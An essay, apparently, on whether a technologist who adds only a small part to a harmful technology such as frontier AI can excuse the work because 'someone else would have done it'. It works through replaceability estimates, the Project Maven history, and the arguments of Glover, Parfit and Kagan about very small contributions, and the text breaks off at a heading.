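# The moral responsibility of a technologist who adds only a small part to a harmful development

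## The question and the terms it needs

Thousands of people contribute to any large technology, and most of them add very little. Some come to believe that the technology will do serious harm and have to decide whether to keep working on it. Other people may later have to judge that decision. Both groups face the no-difference argument, which is that an act is permissible because the harm would be the same, or nearly the same, without it. People can make this argument about an arms factory as easily as about software, but a well-known figure recently made it about artificial intelligence (AI).

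Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, the mathematical learning systems that underlie current AI. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about its dangers. That May he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (reported in Fortune, 2023).

He still believed this in 2026, though it seems to have consoled him less. He told the BBC in January that AI "would have been developed without me" and that he would make the same decisions again, but that it made him very sad to have put his life into it, according to The Indian Express' *They will wipe us out*. In November he told The Guardian, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it." Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* quotes the remark in full but omits "might"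 from the headline. In the same interview he rejected a comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, because thousands of other scientists had worked on neural networks, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. He also feels a duty to use up his whole reputation on warning people, according to Infobae's *Quizás nos hubiera convenido no haberla desarrollado nunca* (2026).

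Hinton gives two defences that are easy to confuse. "Somebody else would have" is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person did not. "Thousands of others worked on it" is a claim about the size of his share. An inventor with a rival one month behind is almost perfectly replaceable even though he has done nearly all the work, while a specialist on a team of thousands may add very little and still be very hard to replace.

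Hinton's word "excuse" also matters. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that something was wrong and asks for less blame, while someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong. Hinton was consoling himself about work he had already done, and for that an excuse may be enough. A young engineer who repeats his sentence while deciding whether to accept a job offer needs a justification, which is much harder to give.

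### The argument in premises

Written out for someone who is still deciding, the argument runs like this:

1. If I do not do this work, someone else will do it about as well and about as soon, so the harm will be the same or nearly the same.
2. A difference of nothing, or next to nothing, does not count against an act.
3. When I decide, I may treat what other people will do as a fixed fact, like the weather.
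4. Nothing counts against taking part in a harmful development except the difference that my taking part makes to the harm.
5. So it is permissible for me to do the work.

Anyone who accepts all four premises must accept the conclusion, so the dispute has to be about the premises. Premise 1 is a factual claim that is often only partly true, because a replacement may arrive late or work less well. *Estimating what would happen without you* tests it. *When each contribution seems too small to matter* tests premise 2 against cases in which many negligible acts add up to a serious harm. The other people in premise 3 may be reasoning about the same choice, which complicates a premise that sounds realistic. *Whether to reason from what others will do* examines it. *Reasons not to take part that do not depend on making a difference* tests premise 4.

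Hinton does not apply premise 3 to everybody. In a November 2026 interview with Channel 4 News, according to Dir.bg's *Кръстникът на AI*, he rejected the claim that work on ever more powerful AI must continue so that China does not overtake the West. That claim closely resembles his own excuse, with countries in place of researchers. He is not necessarily contradicting himself, because his excuse concerns research he finished long ago, whereas governments can still negotiate what happens next.

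### Three questions

People who use the argument often add that, since the work is permissible, nobody can blame them for it. This conflates three questions that need separate answers.

- What ought I to do?
- How much harm does my act cause?
- How much blame do I deserve?

A person has to decide what to do before she acts, using only the evidence she has at the time. How much harm the act causes is a fact about the world that may become known years later or never. Blame depends on the act's effects, but also on what she knew, how free she was and why she did it.

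In one case from the Nazi period, these questions have different answers. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discusses it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and the study notes in Wikisum's *Thompson* outline it. An officer named Gerstein stayed at his post so that nobody could take his place and do worse. Suppose he was right that a successor would have done worse. Then he may well have been right to stay, and people suffered less because he did. But his work still served a murderous organisation, so his contribution to its crimes was grave. A second officer who did exactly the same things for the salary, without ever thinking about who might replace him, would have had the same effects but would deserve far more blame than Gerstein.

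Gerstein's plea, that someone else would have done worse, is also stronger than Hinton's, that someone else would have done the same. Gerstein claims to have made a difference for the better, while Hinton claims only to have made no difference.

### Definitions

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean many things, from having caused an event to deserving punishment for it. The following terms are narrower.

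| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | What a person's work adds to the causes of an outcome, whether or not the outcome would have happened without it | A bricklayer who builds one wall of a prison contributes to the prison, even if another bricklayer was waiting for the job |
| Counterfactual difference | The gap between what happens if the person acts and what would happen if they did not | If the other bricklayer would have finished the wall one day later, the difference is one day |
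| Pivotal | Said of an act on which the outcome depends, given what everyone else does | When a committee passes a motion by five votes to four, each of the five votes is pivotal |
| Overdetermination | A situation in which more contributions are made than the outcome needs, so that no single one is pivotal | When the motion passes by seven votes to two, any one supporter could have switched sides without changing the result |
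| Complicity | Responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, which a person incurs by knowingly taking part in it or helping it | A clerk who knowingly forges papers for a smuggler is complicit in the smuggling |
| Culpability | The degree to which a person deserves blame, which depends on knowledge, control and motive as well as on causation | A driver who hits someone while reading a text message is more culpable than one whose new brakes fail without warning |

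By the usual test of causation, a person causes an outcome if it would not have happened but for what they did. This test fails when an outcome is overdetermined. Suppose two arsonists set fire to the same barn at the same moment, each with enough petrol to burn it down. The barn would have burned down even if one of them had done nothing, so by this test neither of them caused the loss of the barn, which is absurd. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson therefore adopts an amended test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the amended test, an act is also a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If either arsonist had been absent, the other's fire would have been necessary, so both of them caused the loss.

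This repairs the test but settles little about blame. Thompson points out that calling someone a cause only places them among many causal factors. It does not make them the most important one, or morally responsible for the whole result. Picking out one person as "the" cause takes a further judgement about what we had a right to expect of them. His example is an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a spill than the mistakes of the workers on the rig. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, we may still fairly cite him as one of the main causes.

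### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article, Thompson introduced the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people produced together. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute in many ways to a single policy. He thought the two usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical response is to blame whoever is at the top, although leaders have imperfect control over the people below them, and a politician who "accepts full responsibility" often ends the inquiry early. The collective response is to blame everybody equally or only the organisation, which ignores the difference between the official who protested and the one who kept quiet.

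Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. An official is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions are a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who claim compulsion by saying they had no choice usually had other choices but disliked them.

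In the 2017 chapter, he calls the no-difference argument "the excuse from alternative cause". Someone who uses this excuse points to other people who would have done the deed. He objects that each of them could point to someone else in the same way, so if the excuse clears one person it may have to clear them all, and then nobody would be responsible for anything a large organisation does. This is a forceful objection to letting people off, though it seems merely to restate what most of us already believe about organisations. It does less damage to premise 1, because each of a hundred engineers may truthfully say that the project would go on without her, even though it would collapse if all hundred left.

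Thompson also concedes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, everyone's individual faults added together still look small beside the damage. His remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee the design of the organisation, so that someone is clearly responsible for preventing the next failure. This helps an organisation more than it helps a single engineer with doubts. Thompson also observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that when many hands are involved, people who bear some responsibility are less likely to see that they do, a point that bears on her own situation.

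Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. She listed it among four barriers to accountability, alongside treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and selling software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the four levels at which she found many hands. Companies produce software without any one person in charge of every decision. Separate groups write separate modules, often on top of outside code. Finished programs depend on other programs, and the hardware they all run on may also be at fault.

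Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), it massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and an inadequate response to accident reports. Nissenbaum did not regard the deaths as mere accidents. She held that several people, from the machine's operator to the company's executives, should have answered for them, though not equally, in passages that Pecorino reproduces for students in *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*. She also warned against concluding that no one is to blame when it is hard to see who is accountable.

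Machine learning involves even more people. Cooper and colleagues describe the stages of a model's development, from choosing data through training and testing to monitoring after release, often with different people at each stage. Many developers also start from a model trained by another company, which many people helped to build.

None of this supports the no-difference argument, although people often speak as if it did. The Therac-25 deaths resulted from a combination of faults, any one of which might have been harmless without the rest. Several of the people involved may therefore have been pivotal, which is the opposite of overdetermination. Investigators could not easily tell whose fault mattered most, but that was a limit of their evidence. Similarly, an engineer who says "nobody will ever trace this to me" may be right, but her work could still make a difference.

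### The engineer's case

An invented case puts numbers on the argument. An engineer builds software tools for designing computer chips, and she believes that AI is advancing dangerously fast. Two years of her work would make a dangerous system arrive 10 days sooner than if her job were left unfilled. If she left, a replacement would start after 3 months and do the job 90% as well. Each day sooner that the system arrives adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

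These figures are invented for the example and do not describe a real job. Real estimates would have wide margins of error. The case also leaves out any good that faster progress might do, which a real engineer would have to weigh.

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by the probability that the act brings it about. For one day gained, that is a million deaths times 1 in 100,000, or 10 deaths. For 10 days, it is 100 deaths, compared with leaving her position empty. Someone else would fill the position, so her counterfactual difference is smaller than 100 deaths, but it is not zero because her replacement would start later and work less well.

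The chance that her two years of work prove pivotal to a disaster is about 1 in 10,000, even compared with leaving her job unfilled. She will almost certainly never cause a death, and if the disaster does come, no investigator will be able to say whether her 10 days caused it. She could understandably think of her work as harmless, though it is just as understandable that someone looking at the 100 expected deaths would be appalled.

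According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. A researcher who worked on neural networks decades ago might say he could not have known where they would lead. The engineer already believes the danger is real, and nobody is forcing her to stay, so she can only defend herself by arguing that her work changes very little.

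## Estimating what would happen without you

The figure of 100 expected deaths assumes that nobody replaces the engineer. To allow for a replacement, she can estimate her counterfactual difference in five steps.

1. Estimate what her work adds compared with an unfilled post. Her share of the team's total output is a poor guide to this. If the team has engineers to spare and is waiting for computing time, an empty chair may cost it very little.
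2. Estimate the chance that the employer fills the post. It may freeze hiring, find nobody suitable or move the money to another project.
3. Estimate how long the post would stand vacant, including the weeks a newcomer needs to become useful.
4. Estimate how good the replacement would be compared with her.
5. Find out where the replacement would come from. Someone who leaves a rival AI company to take her post stops doing similar work there.

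The first four steps fit into one formula:

D = C[1 − q(1 − g)r]

D is the technologist's counterfactual difference, and C is the effect of her work compared with leaving her post empty. q is the chance that she would be replaced, g is the share of the period for which the post would be vacant, and r is the replacement's quality relative to hers. The product q(1 − g)r is the fraction of her work that somebody else would do anyway.

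In the invented case, C is 10 days, q is 1, g is 0.125 (3 months out of 24) and r is 0.9. The replacement would do 0.875 × 0.9, or about 79%, of her work. Her taking the job therefore makes a difference of 2.125 days, of which 1.25 come from the vacancy and 0.875 from the replacement's slower work. At 10 expected deaths a day, she accounts for about 21 deaths.

So "someone else would do it" is mostly true in her case, and it reduces the expected harm her work adds by nearly four-fifths. Most people would still think the remaining 21 deaths are a strong reason to look for another job.

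The result depends heavily on q, which she probably knows least about. If there is only an even chance that the company fills the post, D rises to about 6.06 days, or 61 expected deaths.

### When the replacement comes from a rival

The formula treats the replacement as someone who would otherwise have had no effect on AI, such as a graduate who would have gone into banking. Suppose instead that the company hires an engineer from a rival, where he was doing equally useful work. In his first 21 months at her company, he adds 7.875 days of progress, and the rival loses the same amount. If the rival leaves his old post empty, her departure slows the field by the full 10 days, as if nobody had replaced her.

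The rival will probably hire someone too. If hiring takes three more months and the newcomer is 90% as good as the man the rival lost, the newcomer adds 6.075 days in the time that remains. The field then loses 3.925 days because the engineer left. Moves between companies cancel out, so the difference she makes is C minus whatever the last person in the chain, who comes from outside the field, adds.

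| What happens if she leaves | Difference in days | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces her | 10 | 100 |
| An outsider certainly replaces her | 2.125 | 21 |
| There is an even chance that an outsider replaces her | 6.06 | 61 |
| A rival's engineer replaces her, and an outsider replaces him | 3.925 | 39 |
| A rival's engineer replaces her, and nobody replaces him | 10 | 100 |

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, called this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect" and used it to criticise the simple comparison between a worker and the next candidate. The arithmetic above also has two weak assumptions. The first is that progress at either company is equally dangerous, which an engineer who thinks the rival reckless would deny. The second is that people take all their usefulness with them when they move, although colleagues keep much of what they taught,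 and a new employer learns methods it did not have. A departure that sets off a round of hiring could therefore spread know-how and slow the field less than the table implies.

### Replaceability in career advice

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill uses replaceability to compare careers. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she turned the job down, someone nearly as good would take it and save nine. Her taking the job therefore saves one extra life a week.

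MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie declines a job as a petrochemical engineer, another engineer will accept it, and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide as before. If she accepts and donates much of her salary, her donations help people and nobody is worse off. He does not defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as a hit man's.

MacAskill's estimate of how much a replacement would do changes from case to case. It is 90% in the charity example and 50% in a later calculation that he describes as conservative. In the petrochemical example, he estimates that the replacement would do at least as much harm as Sophie, because she cares about the climate and the typical petroleum engineer does not. But oil companies try to hire the best candidate. If Sophie gets the job because she would find more oil than the runner-up, she adds to the harm by taking it.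 MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than he describes.

His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and spent his earnings on saving 1,200 Jews. Here r is greater than 1, and D can fall below zero. The engineer could make the same defence only if her replacement were much more productive than she is. With a three-month vacancy, her staying slows the development only if her replacement would work at least 14% faster than she does.

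There is also an economic objection to the whole picture of a fixed number of posts with a queue of applicants for each. In an ordinary labour market, one more willing worker pushes pay down slightly. Employers respond by creating a few more posts, and a few people who would have taken such jobs go elsewhere. Total employment rises by somewhere between zero and one worker. In the simplest textbook model, the rise is

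d ÷ (d + s)

where d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay, and s measures how strongly the number of willing workers responds. If the two are equal, each extra worker enlarges the workforce by half a worker, and the engineer's 10 days shrink only to 5. If the people with the right skills are so few that no rise in pay can produce more of them soon, s is close to zero and she adds almost a whole worker. Christiano (2013), in *Replaceability*, likewise counted the effects on the job market and on other parts of the economy among the consequences of taking a job.

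I would not apply this model to a company whose budget or computing power fixes the number of its researchers. Such a company will not create a post because one more person applies, so the queue is a better model of its hiring.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill helped to found, later took a more cautious view. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) keeps the distinction between what a worker does directly and the difference she makes, but warns against assuming that the difference is small. Employers may find nobody else at the same salary, and the best candidate may be far better than the next. The candidate she displaces also goes to work somewhere else, which in the engineer's case might be another AI company. The charity adds that even if replacement halves the effect, half of a large harm is still a large harm.

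The charity also apologised for sometimes suggesting in its early days that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero after allowing for replacement, and for using this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It had then been slow to correct people who misused the idea. It advised readers to research their particular situation, for example by asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. An engineer could learn more about q by asking her manager this than from any general argument.

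### How scarce the skills are

If frontier AI companies are short of people, the difference the engineer makes is closer to the empty-chair figure. They do seem to be short of people at the very top. Euronews (2026) put the number of people who can build frontier systems at scale at "perhaps only a few hundred". In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report from September 2026, a headhunter estimated that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Both figures are rough guesses, and headhunters get more business when talent looks scarce.

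Vacancies also seem to be lasting longer. Artur Balabanskyy, technology chief of the software firm TapForce, said in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* that AI jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or more. With a six-month vacancy, the difference the engineer makes rises from 2.125 days to 3.25, or about 33 expected deaths. But Balabanskyy was describing a market in which the biggest AI companies hire away other firms' staff. A frontier AI company can outbid most employers and may fill its own vacancies much faster.

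A company often fills its vacancies from its competitors. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left the model team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, within a year, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Judging by figures like these, a company can probably replace nearly everyone who leaves, while the field as a whole replaces far fewer, so an engineer who looks only at her own employer will overestimate how replaceable she is.

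The effect of researchers leaving a company is hard to judge from outside. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported in August 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several top researchers, including Gemini's co-lead, had left for competing companies. The departures may have contributed to the delay, but since the researchers went to rivals, AI development as a whole may not have slowed.

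Most technologists are not among the few hundred. The Chinese report describes a pyramid of pay, with a handful of stars at the top of each company and many more ordinary researchers below them. The engineer who writes chip-design tools may have skills that thousands of other programmers could learn in a few months. Even if her skills are scarce now, they may become less so. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. If an AI system could do her job from the day she left, her employer would have no vacancy to fill by hiring an engineer from a rival.

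### Imitators, students and investors

The discussion so far has covered only the effects of the work the engineer does in her post. People also influence what others work on, and a replacement in the same post may not have the same influence.

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs software for reading and learning, did not train AI models, but he had ideas for reading software that would use them. In notes from March 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he asked whether designing such systems and talking about them publicly would make the dangers of AI worse. An acquaintance told him that he was not important enough for any acceleration he caused to be noticeable. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) accepts that this is basically right about his direct effect.

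He then finds several indirect effects. Young designers look up to him, and his example might draw some of them into AI. Startups copy his work. He wants them to, because he relies on others to turn his research into products, but he does not expect them to adopt his scruples. The copies also attract investors, and he thinks venture capital does almost nothing but accelerate AI. He concludes that these effects add up to more harm than he first supposed.

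Less well-known people have some of the same effects. Our engineer trains junior colleagues, who keep what they learned after she leaves. In one conversation, she might also persuade a friend to join the field instead of designing bridges. If he is half as productive as she is, and a replacement would do the same share of his work as of hers, his two years add about 1.06 days, which raises her total by half.

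These indirect effects need the same discount as direct work. A student who admired Matuschak in 2023 had many other reasons to take up AI, and an investor who passed over one AI startup could fund the next. Matuschak gives no numbers. His argument makes it plausible that a prominent person's indirect effects exceed a negligible direct effect, but it does not show that they are large. The argument is weaker for someone whom nobody imitates.

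It did change what he does. He decided that the reading software was acceptable for now, with many caveats, but that he would not show AI work in progress until he was confident of its benefits. He would also avoid hype and stop enthusing about AI papers on social media. These limits have a drawback, because he develops his ideas partly in public conversation. But they require him to give up much less than leaving the field would, and they reduce the effects that a replacement would be least likely to reproduce.

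Matuschak also warns that work on safety can speed up AI. Researchers invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, to align models with human preferences. The technique also made much more capable models possible. An engineer who moves to a safety team should therefore estimate C for the new job as well.

### Google and Project Maven

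Outsiders seldom learn what happens after a contributor withdraws from a project, but much is known about Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage with AI. Google joined later that year. After the press revealed its role in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019 (The Intercept, 2019). The journalist Kate Conger told PBS that another big cloud company would probably take Google's place.

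Several companies worked on Project Maven after Google's contract ended. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven's staff kept using Google's algorithms, which another firm maintained. Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. The description fits Xnor.ai, whose Maven work ended after Apple acquired it, according to GeekWire. *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* (Silicon UK) reports that Microsoft won a $30 million subcontract starting in 2019 and Amazon a $20 million one starting in 2020. Those subcontracts do not mention Maven, but others under the same deal do.

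Google was also supposed to build a map showing officers everything the algorithms found. When it withdrew, Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, turned to the data company Palantir. Palantir competed with other firms and developed a pilot over about six months, Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The pilot grew into the Maven Smart System. By 2022, American officers were using it to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, up to 267 in a day. Every US combatant command now has it, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

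It is much less clear how much time the Pentagon lost. One member of the Maven team blamed the delay caused by Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken drone strike in Kabul. He thought better AI would have prevented the strike, but Kraus reports no estimate of the delay's length. Palantir's six months don't measure the delay either, because Google would also have needed time to build the map. Google had given the Pentagon nine months' notice, and Cukor was already working with Palantir in 2018. Someone who resigns with long notice similarly helps her employer keep g close to zero.

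The Kabul claim also raises the possibility that the protesters delayed something good. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who started Maven, said the technology "could easily save lives", according to Engadget (2018). One Google engineer who had opposed the contract replied, in Manson's book, that people who say this never specify how. The replacement formula cannot settle their dispute, because it measures only how much of an effect remains after replacement, not whether that effect is good or bad.

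Google's restraint was partial from the start. It published principles that excluded AI for weapons, but it did not rule out other military AI contracts when it gave up Maven (The Intercept, 2018). In 2019 its senior vice president Kent Walker described the withdrawal as a decision about one "discrete contract", according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. Three years later Google took a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge.

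In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say this language does not bind the Pentagon. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter of protest before the deal, and some later resigned, including the researcher Alex Turner. Google has kept some limits. In February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

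Google can now make the no-difference argument. Nolan notes that it can point to OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all accepted similar terms. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers. After Anthropic refused the terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months.

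Maven is good evidence that a customer as rich as the Pentagon will find another supplier, so q was close to 1 for Google as a company. It is weaker evidence about a single engineer, whose replacement may come from a rival's staff. A history like Manson's also could not reveal a delay as short as the engineer's, because nobody would have noticed if Google's withdrawal had set the project back by two days, or even ten.

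## When each contribution seems too small to matter

A delay too short for historians to detect can still affect how many people die. In the invented case, the engineer brings a dangerous system forward by about two days, given that someone else would have done her work if she hadn't. Under premise 2 of the no-difference argument, she can count those two days as nothing. Philosophers have mostly tested this premise on everyday acts, such as leaving a heater on during a power shortage or buying a chicken. One such act seems harmless, but millions together do great harm.

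A contribution can appear to do nothing in two ways. It may always make things worse, but by too little for anyone to notice, like the smoke from one chimney in the sky over a continent. Or it may make a difference only if it carries the total past a threshold, as a vote does. A single vote nearly always changes nothing, but very occasionally it decides an election.

### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover drew this distinction in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer could make the same argument.

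Before answering the scientist, Glover responds to people who say that their acts make only a small difference. Some differences look small only when compared with the whole problem. A donor who saves one person from starvation hardly changes a famine, but that life matters as much as it would if nobody else were hungry. Glover calls this mistake a "size illusion", according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay. The engineer makes the same mistake if she compares her two days with the decades that AI has taken to develop.

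Other differences really are small. During an electricity shortage, one person who keeps a heater on may lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second. That is below the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference people can detect, but it is real, and every additional heater makes the cut longer. An election, by contrast, has what Glover calls an absolute threshold. Against a rival with 1,000 votes, a candidate with 999 loses outright and one with 1,001 wins.

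For harms of this second kind, which come in degrees, Glover proposes a principle of divisibility. If 100 acts like mine add up to one noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm. He defends the principle with a story in which 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still lose all their food. If an unnoticeable loss counted as no harm, we would have to say that none of the bandits did any harm the second time, even though the villagers went just as hungry.

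Spreading a harm over many people therefore does not reduce it. If anyone on Earth might be among the dead, the 21 deaths expected from the engineer's work raise each person's risk of dying by only about 1 in 400 million, an increase comparable to the loss of one bean from each plate.

The bandit example does not refute the chemical weapons scientist's claim that he makes no difference at all, so Glover relies on side effects to argue against him. The scientist could look for more useful research elsewhere, and his refusal might lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him. But Glover admits that these effects will not always be enough. They may even favour taking the job if the scientist has little influence, a large family to feed and hardly any chance of other work.

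### Parfit's five mistakes

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". In Parfit's view, people who reason about group harms tend to make these errors:

1. They credit each person with an equal share of what the group does.
2. They look only at the effects of a single act and ignore what a set of acts does together.
3. They ignore very small chances.
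4. They ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. They ignore effects that nobody can perceive.

Parfit uses the rescue of the miners to argue against the first mistake, which he calls the share-of-the-total view. Four people standing on a platform weigh enough to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Four are already there when a fifth person arrives, who could instead save ten other people alone. If he joins the four, his equal share is 100 ÷ 5, or 20 lives, so on this view he should join them rather than save the ten. But the four can save the miners without him, so if he joins them, the ten die and no additional miners are saved.

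The view also fails in the other direction, as a second case retold in Philosophy Now shows. Only four people can help, and all 100 miners will die if any of the four stays away. One of them could save 50 people elsewhere instead. His equal share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so on this view he should leave, and the 100 miners die so that he can save 50 people.

Hinton appeals to a share of this kind when he remarks on the thousands of other scientists, so his remark has the same weakness. But critics of the no-difference argument cannot rely on shares either, because an engineer with an equally good replacement ready is much more like the fifth man on the platform.

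Parfit's nuclear engineer makes the third mistake. Suppose that each of many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million daily chance of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who ignores all chances that small will ignore every one of these components. If there are 100 reactors with 100 such components each, there are 10,000 components that could fail, and we can expect a catastrophe about every 100 days. The chip engineer's chance of being pivotal, after allowing for her replacement, is about 1 in 47,000, which is more than 20 times the chance the nuclear engineer ignored.

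The best-known case in the chapter concerns the fifth mistake. At first, each of 1,000 torturers has his own victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as he used to.

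Parfit offers two explanations. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, as he believes, then each torturer adds a little to the suffering of 1,000 people, and the sum is large. If pain cannot worsen imperceptibly, no torturer hurts anybody by himself, and his act is wrong because he belongs to a group who together cause great suffering.

To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagines a single torturer who presses his button once, when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer acts wrongly under the first explanation but not under the second, because he isn't part of a group. Parfit is inclined to condemn him but knows many people who would not. Glover considered the same question about the only person in the country who leaves a heater on, and was inclined not to condemn that person. An engineer at a frontier AI company doesn't need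 to settle this dispute, because she works alongside thousands of others and both explanations apply to her.

The second explanation has fared worse. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), the philosopher Eggleston argued that it commits Parfit to saying that mere participation can matter morally, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting equal shares. Parfit himself gave it up in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. The first explanation has critics too. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but found Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable.

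The examples of the torturers and the bandits are a strong argument against premise 2 when each act adds a little harm, but a weaker one in threshold cases, where most acts add none.

### Kagan's expected-harm reply

The philosopher Shelly Kagan addressed thresholds in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He was defending consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of acts make them right or wrong, against the objection that it gives no grounds for condemning an act that changes nothing. Kagan replied that people usually know only that their act probably changes nothing.

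His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. After every 25 sales, the butcher orders another crate, and 25 more birds suffer on a factory farm. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 birds. The expected harm from her purchase is one bird's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

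The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose an AI company puts out one more release for every 100 improvements its engineers make, and each release does 1,000 units of harm. An engineer who has no idea how many improvements her colleagues will make has a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal, so the expected harm of one improvement is

1/100 × 1,000 = 10 units

This is also the average harm per improvement. Larger batches don't change the result. If a release took 500 improvements and did 5,000 units of harm, her chance would be a fifth as large and the harm five times as large.

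Whether an improvement makes a difference depends on how many are made in total, not on whether it is the hundredth. It is natural to picture the hundredth as the one that does the damage, and Kagan starts with a similar picture before correcting it. If the engineers make 250 improvements in a year, the company puts out two releases. Holding back any one improvement, even the hundredth, would not change that, because the next would take its place. If they make exactly 300, all of them are pivotal, because holding back any one would leave the company with two releases instead of three and prevent 1,000 units of harm. Yet the three releases do only 3,000 units of harm, so the amounts that each engineer could have prevented need not add up to the total.

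Kagan allows one exception. Suppose the shopper has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Hers would be the 67th, no crate depends on it, and her expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to her buying one, apart from any effect on other people's habits. He thinks such knowledge is very rare. It may be less rare in an office where everyone can see the project schedule.

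### Buffers

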